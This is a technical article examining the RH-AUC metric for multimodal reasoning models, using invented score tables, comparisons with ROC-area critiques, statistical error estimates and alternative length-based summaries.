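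In the worked example, pooling the scores of Models 2 and 3 would give the same areas of 0.70 and 0.30, because both models range from 40 to 60 in reasoning and from 50 to 70 in perception. Adding a third model with a wider range to the pool would change both areas.

Liu and colleagues seem more likely to have rescaled the scores within each model than across all nine, though the published areas, which run from 0.46 to 0.63, don't prove it. If they had rescaled across all nine, each model's curve would cover only part of the horizontal axis, and since no curve can be higher than 1, its area couldn't exceed the share of the axis it covered. Every model's own reasoning scores would then have to span at least 46% of the range for the whole group, and the best model's at least 63%. This is possible if length affects the scores more than the choice of model does. Rescaling within each model produces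 areas around 0.5 without any such condition.

The paper's Hugging Face page lists Liu and colleagues' code repository, MLRM-Halu. The script that computed the areas would show which normalisation they used. Anyone who reports an RH-AUC for a new model should state which normalisation they used, because areas computed in the two ways aren't comparable.

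## What does RH-AUC reward, and what does it miss?

Liu and colleagues intend a higher RH-AUC to mean that a model balances reasoning and perception better across generation lengths. One way to check this is to apply the formula to small sets of scores where one model is obviously better. The cases below are invented and don't come from a published critique. Real curves have more points and are less tidy, but the arithmetic is the same.

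The first cases rescale the scores within each model, which is the more likely reading of the definition:

| | Short | Medium | Long | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (40, 70) | (50, 60) | (60, 50) | 0.50 |
| Model 4 | (40, 50) | (50, 60) | (60, 70) | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | (40, 70) | (50, 68) | (60, 50) | 0.70 |
| Model 5 | (10, 30) | (20, 28) | (30, 10) | 0.70 |
| Model 2 with better perception at short length | (40, 90) | (50, 68) | (60, 50) | 0.475 |

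### Opposite trends

As traces get longer, Model 1 trades perception for reasoning, while Model 4 improves in both. After rescaling, Model 1's points are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and Model 4's are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). These are the two diagonals of the same square, and half of the square is below each of them:

Model 1: 0.5/2 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.5/2 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.50

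Model 4: 0.5/2 × (0 + 0.5) + 0.5/2 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.50

The same thing can happen when the points don't lie on a straight line. A model that scores (40, 50), (50, 68) and (60, 70) improves in both abilities at every step and has an area of 0.70. Model 2 has the same area, although its perception score falls by 20 points.

This result is awkward for RH-AUC because opposite trends were a large part of the case against simple averages. Models 1 and 4 have the same average at medium length, and RH-AUC doesn't separate them either. The average does separate them at the other two lengths, with Model 1 ahead by 10 points and then Model 4 ahead by 10.

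The area also doesn't reward models for having no trade-off. Model 4 loses nothing by reasoning for longer, yet its area is smaller than Model 2's. To interpret an area, a reader has to know whether the curve rises or falls, which the scores used to compute it show.

### How good the model is

Model 5 scores 30 points lower than Model 2 in reasoning and 40 points lower in perception at every length, but rescaling removes these differences. At medium length, for example, Model 5's perception score of 28 becomes (28 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.9, and Model 2's 68 also becomes 0.9. The two rescaled curves are therefore identical, and both areas are 0.70.

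Rescaling would help if the models had answered question sets of different difficulty. Suppose Model 5 were Model 2 tested on a much harder set. Rescaling would remove the difference in difficulty and correctly show that perception declines in the same pattern on both sets. But all models on RH-Bench answer the same 1,000 questions, so a difference in level is a difference between the models, and it is probably the first thing a buyer would want to know.

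Rescaling can also lower a model's area when the model improves. Suppose a developer raises Model 2's perception score at short length from 70 to 90 and changes nothing else. The perception scores now range from 50 to 90, so the 68 at medium length becomes (68 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.45 instead of 0.9. The area falls from 0.70 to (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475, even though the curve's average height in the original units rises from 64% to 69%.

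The same thing happens with reasoning. If Model 2's reasoning score at the long length rises from 60 to 80, its score of 50 at medium length is only a quarter of the way up the new range, and the area falls to 0.575. A lower score can also raise the area. If Model 2's perception score at the long length drops from 50 to 30, its area rises slightly, to 0.725.

In all three cases, the changed score is the model's own highest or lowest, which sets the scale for the others. Raising the best perception score moves the middle one down on that scale, and lowering the worst moves it up. An improvement at medium length raises the area as long as the score there stays within the existing range. But a developer targeting RH-AUC could raise it by making the model worse at one end of the length range, and a training method that helped most at one end could appear harmful.

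### Lengths where reasoning has levelled off

Suppose a model's reasoning and perception scores are (40, 70) at short length, (60, 65) at medium and (61, 40) at long. Going from short to medium raises reasoning by 20 points and lowers perception by 5, which is a good exchange. Going from medium to long raises reasoning by one point and lowers perception by 25, which almost nobody would want. After rescaling, the middle point becomes (20/21, 25/30), or about (0.95, 0.83), and the area is about 0.89, much higher than for any model in the table.

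To see why, we can rewrite the sum of the trapezoids as a weighted average of the rescaled perception scores. Each length gets half the gap in rescaled reasoning between the points on either side of it. The first and last points have a neighbour on only one side, so they get half the gap to that neighbour. For three lengths in ascending order of reasoning, with *r* as the rescaled reasoning score at the middle one, the weights are

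short: *r* / 2  medium: 1 / 2  long: (1 − *r*) / 2

For Model 2, *r* is 0.5. For the new model it is about 0.95:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for Model 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Weights for the new model | 48% | 50% | 2% |

The long setting therefore has almost no effect on the new model's area, because the reasoning score barely changes between the medium and long settings. In the original units, the average height of the curve is about 67%, while the plain average of the three perception scores is about 58%.

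The collapse in perception at the long setting raises this model's area, because the lowest score sets the bottom of the scale. With only the first two lengths, the area would be 0.50, as it is for any model tested at two lengths whose scores differ on both axes. Adding the long setting, which nobody should use, raises it to 0.89. If perception there fell to 10% instead of 40%, the 65% at medium length would sit higher on the scale, and the area would rise to 0.93.

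When perception falls as reasoning rises, RH-AUC is highest for models whose perception stays close to its own best until reasoning is close to its own best, then drops sharply over the last small gain in reasoning. This pattern is plausible, since Tian and colleagues found a late decline on questions that need careful reading of an image. RH-AUC gives the least weight to the lengths where such a decline occurs.

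### Hand's objection to the ROC area

In a well-known criticism of the area under the ROC curve, *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) similarly argued that the area weights false positives and false negatives differently for each classifier.

Suppose again that a program flags answers as hallucinated when their scores exceed a threshold. It can miss a hallucination or flag a sound answer by mistake, and one error may be worse than the other. The threshold that gives the smallest total loss depends on the ratio between the harms of the two errors. If missing a hallucination is ten times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the best threshold will be low. Averaging a program's performance over many thresholds therefore also averages over many of these ratios, provided that the user always picks the best threshold for each ratio.

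Hand showed that the ROC area is equivalent to such an average, with each threshold weighted by how many of the program's own scores fall near it. Suppose one program's scores cluster around the threshold that suits a ratio of 2 to 1, and another's around the threshold for 10 to 1. The first program's area then mostly reflects performance when a missed hallucination is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the second's when it is ten times as bad. But the harm from a missed hallucination depends on what the answers are for, not on which program checks them. Hand compares using the area this way to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

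RH-AUC's perception scale depends on the model's own scores. For the original Model 2, one point of perception is a twentieth of the rescaled axis. After the improvement at short length, it is a fortieth, so each point counts half as much. The weights on the lengths also depend on the model. As the table above shows, two models tested at the same three settings can have weights of 25% and 2% on the longest one.

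The reply to Hand came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept the derivation but reject its assumption that users always choose the best threshold, which they call "overly optimistic". Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. If we instead draw the cost ratio at random and set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen item, the expected loss depends on the area in the same way for every program. When the two classes count equally, it is

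expected loss = (1 − area) / 2 + 1/4

Even a program that separates the classes perfectly has an expected loss of 1/4 by this formula, because a random threshold is often a bad one.

Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's objection doesn't affect the ROC area's other meaning, as a probability about pairs of items, because that probability doesn't depend on misclassification costs or thresholds. RH-AUC has no similar second meaning that would still hold if it failed as an average over settings.

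Hand's own remedy, the H measure, fixes the weights on the cost ratios in advance. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of the ROC area reject these weights as unnatural and as a guess about costs. Even if the weights are a guess, they apply equally to all the programs in a comparison, a property RH-AUC lacks.

### Could the user just stop earlier?

One could argue that 0.89 is a fair RH-AUC for the model that scores (40, 70), (60, 65) and (61, 40). A sensible user would choose the medium setting, where reasoning is within one point of the model's best and perception is within five. The drop in perception to 40 at the long setting would not affect this user, so by this argument it should hardly count.

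This is a good point about the model, which does have an excellent setting. It defends the area less well, because it relies on an assumption that Flach and colleagues reject for thresholds. The user has to know where the collapse begins and be able to keep the model from reaching that point, which effort settings don't guarantee.

If users can choose the best setting, it would be simpler to report the scores at that setting. Lengths that no sensible user would choose should then have no effect on the area, but they do. The long setting raised this model's area from 0.50 to 0.89. In other cases, an unwanted setting lowers the area, as in the sorting example below.

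RH-AUC weights a model's results as if a user picked a target reasoning score at random, with every value between the model's lowest and highest scores equally likely, and then mixed two neighbouring length settings to hit it. It is hard to think of anyone who uses a model this way. The target would be between 40% and 60% for Model 2, and between 10% and 30% for Model 5. This differs from picking one of the three lengths at random, which would give each length a third of the weight.

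### Normalising across models

Several of these problems come from rescaling each model separately. If we instead rescale using the lowest and highest scores across all the models in a comparison, differences in level reappear. Pooling Models 2 and 5 in this way gives areas of 0.36 and 0.09, which ranks the better model first. When we pool the original Model 2 with the version that has better perception at short length, the improvement now raises the area from 0.35 to 0.475.

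With pooling, Models 1 and 4 still have the same area, because they cover the same ranges. Pooling also doesn't correct the weights on the lengths, which depend on the gaps between reasoning scores. It creates a new problem for models whose scores barely change with length.

Suppose the pooled reasoning scores run from 40 to 60 and the pooled perception scores from 50 to 70. Model 6 scores (58, 68), (59, 68) and (60, 68), which become (0.9, 0.9), (0.95, 0.9) and (1, 0.9). Its area is

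0.05/2 × (0.9 + 0.9) + 0.05/2 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.09

Model 1's area on the same scale is 0.50, yet almost any user would prefer Model 6. At short length, Model 6 scores 2 points lower than Model 1 in perception but 18 points higher in reasoning. At medium length, it is better in both. At long length, it matches Model 1 in reasoning and scores 18 points higher in perception.

Model 6's curve is high but very narrow, so the area under it is small. Rescaling within the model wouldn't help, because Model 6's perception score never changes and its area would be undefined.

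Pooling doesn't guarantee that a better model gets a larger area. If Model 6's reasoning score at short length fell from 58 to 40, its curve would cover the whole width of the square at a height of 0.9, and its pooled area would rise from 0.09 to 0.90.

Pooled areas also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Model 2 has had areas of 0.70, 0.36 and 0.35 in the examples so far, with the same scores each time. That would be only a nuisance if the ranking stayed the same, but it can change too. Here are two more invented models, first compared with each other and then in a pool with a third, which scores (40, 40), (50, 45) and (60, 50):

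| | Short | Medium | Long | Area, two models | Area, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | (50, 70) | (55, 70) | (60, 70) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second model | (40, 64) | (50, 62) | (60, 60) | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The first model is at least as good as the second in both abilities at every length, and it has the larger area when only those two are in the pool. Adding the third model lowers the bottom of the perception scale from 60 to 40, which moves the second model's curve from near the bottom of the scale to about three-quarters of the way up. Because that curve is twice as wide as the first model's, the second model now has the larger area. Adding a poor model to a leaderboard that uses pooled areas could therefore reverse the order of the top two entries.

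### Sorting and ties

Sorting the settings by reasoning score also causes problems when reasoning rises and then falls. For example, a model might score (40, 70), (50, 65), (58, 60), (50, 52) and (45, 45) on (reasoning, perception), from the shortest traces to the longest. Its reasoning peaks at the third length, and its perception falls throughout.

Sorting puts the longest setting, (45, 45), directly after the shortest, (40, 70). The two settings with a reasoning score of 50 are tied, so they can go in either order. Rescaled within the model, the perception scores of 70, 45, 65, 52 and 60 become 1, 0, 0.8, 0.28 and 0.6. The tied points have no gap between them, so the sum has three trapezoids:

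65 before 52: 0.139 × (1 + 0) + 0.139 × (0 + 0.8) + 0.222 × (0.28 + 0.6) ≈ 0.45

52 before 65: 0.139 × (1 + 0) + 0.139 × (0 + 0.28) + 0.222 × (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.49

Breaking an exact tie wouldn't help much, because one extra correct answer on RH-Bench would still decide which of the two points comes first, and so whether the area is about 0.45 or 0.49.

The second setting scores at least as high on reasoning as either of the two longest settings and higher on perception, so there is no reason to choose either of them. Without them, the area would have been 0.53. Testing unwanted lengths lowers the area here, but nearly doubled it in the earlier case.

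The same problem arose in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. Its function *sklearn.metrics.auc* once had an option to sort the points before computing the area. An early version of the documentation warned that, if there were ties, the result "will be wrong" for a curve that doesn't ascend, as a trade-off curve normally doesn't, because the sorting was designed for the upward slope of a ROC curve. The developers later withdrew the option, saying they had added it only for ROC curves and that tiny rounding errors could change the order of the points and significantly affect the area. As of 2026, the function has no sorting option and requires the x-values to be in ascending or descending order already.

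That requirement would also be a useful check for RH-AUC. If sorting changes the order of the lengths, anyone reporting the area should at least mention it.

### Does the area reveal stability?

Liu and colleagues write that their metric reveals "both the model's optimal balance and its stability" across lengths. Stability would ordinarily mean that scores don't change much as traces get longer.

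RH-AUC doesn't always distinguish a model with stable perception from one whose perception declines with length. For example, two models might both score 40, 50 and 60 on reasoning at three lengths, while one scores 60 on perception at every length and the other scores 80, 60 and 40. Both average 60% on perception, although the second loses half its accuracy between the shortest length and the longest. If we pool their scores, both curves also have an area of 0.50, because the second model's lead at the shortest length offsets its deficit at the longest.

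Rescaling within each model makes things worse. The first model's area is then undefined. If we change its perception scores slightly, to 61, 60 and 59, its area is 0.50, the same as the other model's, even though its scores fall by 2 points and the other model's fall by 40.

More generously, "stable" can be read as staying good at every length, which a pooled area partly reflects. On the same scale, a model with perception scores of 80, 80 and 80 would have an area of 1, compared with 0.50 for the model that falls from 80 to 40. But a model that scores 60 at every length would also get 0.50, so a low area can mean either that perception declined or that it was mediocre from the start.

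Stability therefore has to be measured separately. The simplest measure is the gap between the highest and lowest perception scores, which is 0 for the model that stays at 60 and 40 for the one that falls from 80 to 40. The gap would also be 40 for a model that improved from 40 to 80, so it is better to report the direction of the change too. The token counts also matter, because a loss of 40 points between 100 and 200 tokens is a very different problem from the same loss between 100 and 10,000.

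Liu and colleagues support their claim that larger models are more stable with a graph of reasoning accuracy at different lengths, rather than with RH-AUC. The graph shows directly that the smaller models' accuracy drops noticeably on long traces.

The claim about "optimal balance" has a similar weakness, because a user looking for the best balance needs to know which setting to choose, and an area doesn't identify one. The total of the two scores is highest at the medium setting for Model 2 and at the long setting for Model 4, and it is the same at every setting for Model 1. A user couldn't infer this from areas of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.50.

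### The shape of the curve

RH-AUC does capture the shape of the curve between its ends. It can therefore distinguish Model 2 from Model 3, which have the same scores at their shortest and longest lengths but areas of 0.70 and 0.30.

When perception keeps falling as reasoning rises, the straight-line area of 0.50 is a useful reference point. A larger area generally means that most of the loss in perception comes late, after much of the gain in reasoning, and a smaller area means that the loss comes early. When many lengths are tested, the area summarizes this pattern more conveniently than a long table of score pairs, and it uses every pair instead of one chosen by the tester.

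The comparison works for Models 2 and 3 because their curves have the same endpoints, so rescaling changes both in the same way. It would also work reasonably well for two versions of one model, before and after a change in training, if the highest and lowest scores stayed about the same. A researcher can check this by reporting those four numbers next to each area. If the numbers differ a lot between versions, a difference in area may come from the scale instead of the shape of the curve.

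Model 2's curve is also never below Model 3's, so anyone who values both abilities would prefer Model 2, whatever weight they give to each. The area only confirms what the plot already shows. When two curves cross, the preference depends on where along the curves the user will operate. Hand warns that one ROC curve can have the larger area even though the other is better at almost every threshold people will actually use.

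Curves often cross when programs are of similar quality, and those are the programs people most need help choosing between. Hand cites a 1998 experiment in which Provost and colleagues compared several programs on ten datasets and found that a single program's curve was best throughout on only one of them. Trade-off curves for similar language models may well cross just as often. The model that stays at 60% perception and the one that falls from 80% to 40% cross at a reasoning score of 50%. The first suits someone who needs more reasoning than that, and the second suits someone who can manage with less.

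## What did RH-AUC find about nine models, and how firm is it?

Liu and colleagues computed RH-AUC for nine reasoning models and drew conclusions about model size, training method and training data. The scores weakly support some of these conclusions, but the differences are small and the table gives no margins of error.

All nine models are based on Qwen2.5-VL and have either 3 or 7 billion parameters (3B or 7B), the numbers adjusted during training. They are small models from early 2025, far weaker than those people use today. In the table, "RL" means reinforcement learning and "imitation" means earlier training on worked examples. Scores are percentages, and training examples are in thousands, with perception first.

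| Model | Training | Perception score | Reasoning score | Training examples | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL only | 62.3 | 51.8 | 20 + 63 | 0.63 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL only | 60.3 | 54.0 | none listed + 6 | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL only | 62.0 | 54.0 | none listed + 15 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | imitation, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 | 25 + 25 | 0.54 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL only | 52.8 | 45.6 | 20 + 63 | 0.53 |
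| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL only | 63.3 | 50.4 | 62 + 8 | 0.52 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | imitation, then RL | 50.6 | 42.5 | 6 + 3 | 0.47 |
| LLM-R1-3B | RL only | 48.7 | 43.8 | 65 + 40 | 0.46 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | imitation, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 | 80 + 77 | 0.46 |

The two accuracy columns seem to show each model at its ordinary reasoning length, while the areas summarise several lengths, so readers can't recompute the areas from this table.

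Seven of the eighteen accuracies can't come from a single pass through 500 equally weighted questions. Each question would be worth 0.2 points, so a model could score 48.6 or 48.8 but not 48.7. The researchers may have averaged several runs, or averaged the source datasets separately. Either method probably makes little difference to the scores, but it affects how large their errors are.

### Model size

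The 3B models have an average area of about 0.49 and the 7B models about 0.55, but Ocean-R1-3B has a larger area than two of the 7B models. Of the 84 ways to pick three areas out of nine, 8 give an average as low as that of the 3B models. If model size had no effect on area, a gap like this would therefore occur about one time in ten.

Ocean-R1 provides the best evidence for an effect of size, because the table lists the same training method and amounts of data for both versions. Its area rises from 0.53 at 3B to 0.63 at 7B. But this is only one pair of models, and leaving out the larger version would lower the 7B average to 0.53.

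The plain accuracies show the advantage of size much more clearly than RH-AUC does. Every 7B model scores higher in perception than every 3B model, and the 7B averages are about 10 points higher in perception and 7 in reasoning. It is much less certain whether larger models also lose less perception as their reasoning improves, which is what RH-AUC was meant to measure.

### Training method

The six models trained with reinforcement learning alone have an average RH-AUC of about 0.54, and the three that began with imitation average 0.49. Size doesn't explain the gap, because two-thirds of the models in each group are 7B. But the gap could be due to chance, since 11 of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine models give an average as low as the imitation group's. At 3B, the one model that began with imitation scores 0.47, between the two trained with reinforcement learning alone, which score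 0.46 and 0.53.

Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation gives a model rigid reasoning habits, so it writes redundant text that interferes with reading the image. In their example, OpenVLThinker reasons at length about a photograph and wrongly concludes that a shoe is already tied, while Ocean-R1 writes a shorter trace and identifies the relevant detail.

The lengths in the paper's table fit this explanation. On perception questions, the models whose training began with imitation averaged 161 tokens, and the others averaged 122. But OpenVLThinker-7B, the paper's example of the harm from imitation, has a higher RH-AUC than ThinkLite-VL-7B, which had no imitation stage.

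The developers of these models also used different data, so training method isn't the only difference between them. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that imitation can even help perception. Training on text corrected some of the models' mistakes on simple questions about geometric figures, such as whether lines are parallel. Geometric figures are very different from photographs of shoes, but the result makes it unlikely that imitation always damages perception. The content of the worked examples may matter more than the imitation itself.

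### Training data

The results readily support the claim that the amount of training data matters little. R1-OneVision-7B and LLM-R1-3B had the most training examples, 157,000 and 105,000, and tied for the smallest area. MM-R1-7B had the fewest, 6,000, and the second-largest area. Across all nine models, the correlation between the total number of examples and the area is about −0.34.

The claim that the kind of data matters also has some support. If we count the unlisted perception data as zero, the share of examples that are reasoning problems correlates with the area at about 0.60. But with nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and neither figure does.

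Some of the cases Liu and colleagues cite fit their argument poorly. They credit ThinkLite-VL's large amount of perception data for its strong balance, but its area of 0.52 is below the 7B average. They also credit MM-Eureka's larger mathematical dataset, but MM-R1 had less than half as many examples and a larger area. And since the two versions of Ocean-R1 apparently had the same data, the data can't explain the gap of 0.10 between them.

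Liu and colleagues say this part of their work is observational. They took the training details from published documentation and didn't retrain any models. A proper test would train the same base model on different mixtures of data while holding the total amount fixed, then vary the total while holding the mixture fixed.

### Where the areas and the accuracies disagree

ThinkLite-VL-7B scores 4.1 points higher than OpenVLThinker-7B in perception and 1.5 points higher in reasoning, but its RH-AUC is lower, at 0.52 against 0.54. LLM-R1-3B and R1-OneVision-7B both have an RH-AUC of 0.46, although R1-OneVision-7B scores 7 points higher in perception and about the same in reasoning.

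These cases are exceptions. The nine models make 36 pairs, and in 28 of them one model is ahead on both accuracies. Of those 28 pairs, that model has the larger area in 24, the same area in one and the smaller area in three. The correlation between a model's average accuracy and its area is about 0.79.

This agreement is a little surprising if the researchers rescaled the scores within each model, because that removes any difference in overall level between models. It is the best evidence that they pooled the scores of all nine models before rescaling, but pooling doesn't easily explain the area of LLM-R1-3B.

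LLM-R1-3B has the lowest perception score of the nine and the second-lowest reasoning score. The highest scores in the table are 63.3 for perception and 54.0 for reasoning, so with pooling its curve should stop well short of the right-hand edge of the plot and stay well below the top. Suppose that its ordinary scores are about the best it can manage at any length, and that the lowest score in the pool is 20% for both abilities. Even if its perception stayed at 48.7% along the whole curve, the area would be at most

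(43.8 − 20) / (54.0 − 20) × (48.7 − 20) / (63.3 − 20) ≈ 0.70 × 0.66 ≈ 0.46

So the published 0.46 would require LLM-R1-3B's reasoning score to drop to about 20% at some length, and some model's perception score to drop about as far. That is no better than guessing on a multiple-choice question with four or five options. Scores could fall that low if the researchers included very short or empty traces. The calculation would also fail if LLM-R1-3B did much better at some unusual length. Rescaling within each model is still the likelier method, but this is only an inference from the published numbers.

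If it is right, the smaller area for ThinkLite-VL doesn't contradict its higher accuracies or establish that the model is less stable. Its perception might decline earlier than OpenVLThinker's as its reasoning improves, but an unusually good perception score at one end of its curve could also have stretched the scale and lowered the area. The tie between LLM-R1-3B and R1-OneVision-7B would be no more surprising than the one between the invented Models 2 and 5. The agreement in the other 24 pairs would mean either that better models tend to have better-shaped curves or that it was a coincidence among nine related models.

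Kong and colleagues provide an outside comparison for four of the models by counting how often each model's description of an image mentions an object that isn't there. The rate was 30.7% for ThinkLite-VL, 31.7% for OpenVLThinker, 34.0% for MM-Eureka and 36.7% for R1-OneVision. As on RH-Bench, ThinkLite-VL has the best perception result of the four and R1-OneVision the worst, but RH-AUC puts ThinkLite-VL third. That placing is acceptable if RH-AUC measures only the shape of the curve, but it would mislead someone who used the area to rank models by how little they hallucinate.

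### How much could be chance?

A model that can answer 55% of all questions of a certain kind won't score exactly 55% on every set of 500. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The gap between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so even ThinkLite-VL's 4.1-point lead over OpenVLThinker in perception could be due to chance.

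Chance matters more for an area, because rescaling magnifies it. Suppose an invented model has a true reasoning score of 50% and a true perception score of 60% at every length, and a researcher measures it at five lengths with fresh questions each time. The highest and lowest of five such measurements will differ by about 5 points on average. Min-max normalisation then stretches those 5 points to the full scale from 0 to 1, just as it would a real difference of 30 points. One set of results, sorted by reasoning score, might be:

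| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Perception score | 61.0 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |

The area is 0.56, and the plot appears to show a modest trade-off, with most of the perception loss coming late. Putting the same five perception scores in a different order could give an area anywhere from 0.44 to 0.59, a range that includes eight of the nine published areas.

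When the gaps between the scores also vary by chance, the areas for a model whose true scores don't change with length, measured at five lengths, have a standard deviation of roughly 0.14. The nine published areas have a standard deviation of only 0.06, so they are probably not pure noise. We would expect areas this close together from models whose scores really change with length, since any fairly steady rise or fall gives an area near 0.5.

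### Why shared questions help

The example with fresh questions overstates the error, because RH-Bench uses the same questions at every length. If the 500 perception questions are slightly too hard, the model's score will be slightly too low at every length, and the rescaling subtracts that shared error. The remaining error comes from questions that the model gets right at one length and wrong at another.

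Suppose 50 of the 500 answers switch between right and wrong, in either direction, from one length to another. If the true scores are equal, the standard error of the difference is about √50 / 500, or 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 if each length used a separate set of questions. This is equivalent to an error of about 1 point in each score, so five measurements of a model whose true score does not change with length would span 2 or 3 points instead of 5.

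When a model's true scores are flat across generation lengths, this improvement does not make the area more reliable, because the rescaling stretches a 2-point range to the full scale just as it does a 5-point range. Shared questions help only when the true scores change by much more than the remaining error.

Suppose a model is measured at three lengths, and its reasoning score rises steadily by 10 points while its perception score falls by 10. If each score has an error of 1 point, the area has a standard error of about 0.09. This drops to about 0.04 if both scores change by 20 points. The difference in area between two such models would have a standard error of about 0.12 with 10-point changes and 0.06 with 20-point changes.

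By either standard, the difference of 0.02 between ThinkLite-VL and OpenVLThinker is too small to tell them apart. The difference of 0.17 between the top and bottom models would be fairly convincing if the scores changed by 20 points, but not if they changed by 10. Even "fairly convincing" is a bit generous, because the models at the top and bottom of any list are there partly by luck.

### How to put an interval on the area

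Since the area depends on sorted and rescaled scores, no simple formula gives its error. Resampling the questions (a method statisticians call the *bootstrap*) works around this:

1. For each model, make a table with a row for every question and a column for every reasoning length, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Draw 500 reasoning questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and do the same for the perception questions. Keep each question's results at all lengths together.
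3. Recompute the scores, the highest and lowest values, the sorting and the area.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the areas is an approximate 95% interval.

Keeping each row together preserves the benefit of shared questions, whereas resampling each length separately treats the errors as independent and usually makes the interval too wide. Step 3 has to include the rescaling because the highest and lowest scores are also uncertain. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same drawn questions for both and find the interval for the difference between their areas. With pooled normalisation, each draw has to include every model in the pool.

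The interval will be rough when a model's scores barely change, because the best and worst lengths will differ between draws. A very wide interval is still useful then, because it shows that the curve has no reliable shape. Resampling can't remove a bias that affects every draw, such as the bias from steering a model with directions computed from the test questions.

The method needs the answer to every question at every length. Publishing such data is practical, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* offers 253,207 individual responses to 1,000 questions from MathVista, one of the sources of RH-Bench.

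Resampling questions also leaves out variation between runs, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Roboflow, which sells computer vision software, reports the average and range of three runs for current models in its *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9% at low effort and 94.0% at high effort. That 1.1-point gain was slightly smaller than the 1.3-point spread between the three high-effort runs, which ranged from 93.4% to 94.7%. Rescaling each model's scores before computing the area would stretch differences this small into a full-sized curve.

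An interval also applies only to the models tested. All nine are based on Qwen2.5-VL, so any peculiarity in how it handles images could appear in all of them. Even very precise areas wouldn't establish that size or training method has the same effect in another model family.

### Has anyone else used RH-AUC?

No later paper seems to report an RH-AUC for any model, though one may exist. The Hugging Face page for Liu and colleagues' paper links to no models, datasets or demonstrations that cite it. It therefore seems that no one has independently replicated their nine RH-AUC values or published values for newer models to compare them with.

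The RH-AUC paper's observation that reasoning models may hallucinate more about images has had more influence than its metric. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), which studies whether reasoning traces stay faithful to the image, cites the paper. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) also cites it, and found that trace length predicts hallucination with an area under the ROC curve (a different measure from RH-AUC) of 0.776. This means a hallucinated answer has a longer trace than a sound one about 78% of the time, though harder questions may account for part of this.

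Other researchers tested some of the same models with different measures. Kong and colleagues used nine benchmarks, including three of the datasets that supply RH-Bench's perception questions, but not RH-Bench itself. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also tested four of the nine models. Its measures include yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and the share of sentences that contain a hallucination.

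Several recent papers look for the point in a trace where the error begins, which the area under a curve can't show. Huang and colleagues mark hallucinations step by step, and *ReactBench* (2026) sorts them by cause and traces each one to a more specific fault in the reasoning. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about each next token. Over 70% of errors came immediately after a word such as "However" at which the model was highly uncertain and paid little attention to the image. Developers can use such results to decide where to intervene. Qian and colleagues, for instance, rewarded their model during training for attending to the image at those points.

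## What other summaries cover a range of lengths, and when does each fit?

RH-AUC uses scores from several reasoning lengths, but the result doesn't show how good the model is or how long it reasons. Other summaries show one or both of these. They suit different users, and which of the six invented models comes out best depends on the summary used.

### Area over length

The simplest alternative puts reasoning length on the horizontal axis and one score on the vertical axis. The area under the line, divided by the range of lengths, is the average score over that range:

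area over length = sum of (T_next − T) / 2 × (score_next + score), divided by (longest T − shortest T)

Suppose a researcher measures the six models at 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Model 2's perception scores are 70, 68 and 50, so its average is

(50 × (68 + 70) + 50 × (50 + 68)) / 200 = (6,900 + 5,900) / 200 = 64%

The same calculation gives 24% for Model 5. RH-AUC gives these two models the same area, but this calculation shows the 40-point gap between them.

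Readers can also see how much weight each length gets. With lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, every model's scores get weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. With lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the weights are about 5%, 50% and 45%, because the gap between the last two lengths is much wider. If we average both abilities, Models 1 and 4 tie at 55% with the even spacing, but Model 4 leads by 59% to 55% with the wide spacing. They tie again on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space. Neither axis is correct in itself, but readers can see which one the researcher chose, and it is the same for every model.

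The length axis should show the tokens a model used rather than its token budget. In *ReasonLab*, raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.48 to 2.10 points of accuracy across four model families, which typically used a small part of the budget. Plotting accuracy against the budget would show steady accuracy at lengths the models never reached.

Computer scientists have long used areas like this to evaluate *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. They cut each reasoning trace at a series of token counts, made the model answer from what it had written, and computed an area they call the Anytime Index. It is meant for users who don't know how many tokens a model will get. In one example,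 two ways of prompting Grok-3-mini both satisfied about 95% of the constraints in a trip-planning test by 800 tokens. One had reached 90% by 350 tokens, while the other stayed around 84% until it jumped at 500 to 600. The first has the higher index because it improved earlier.

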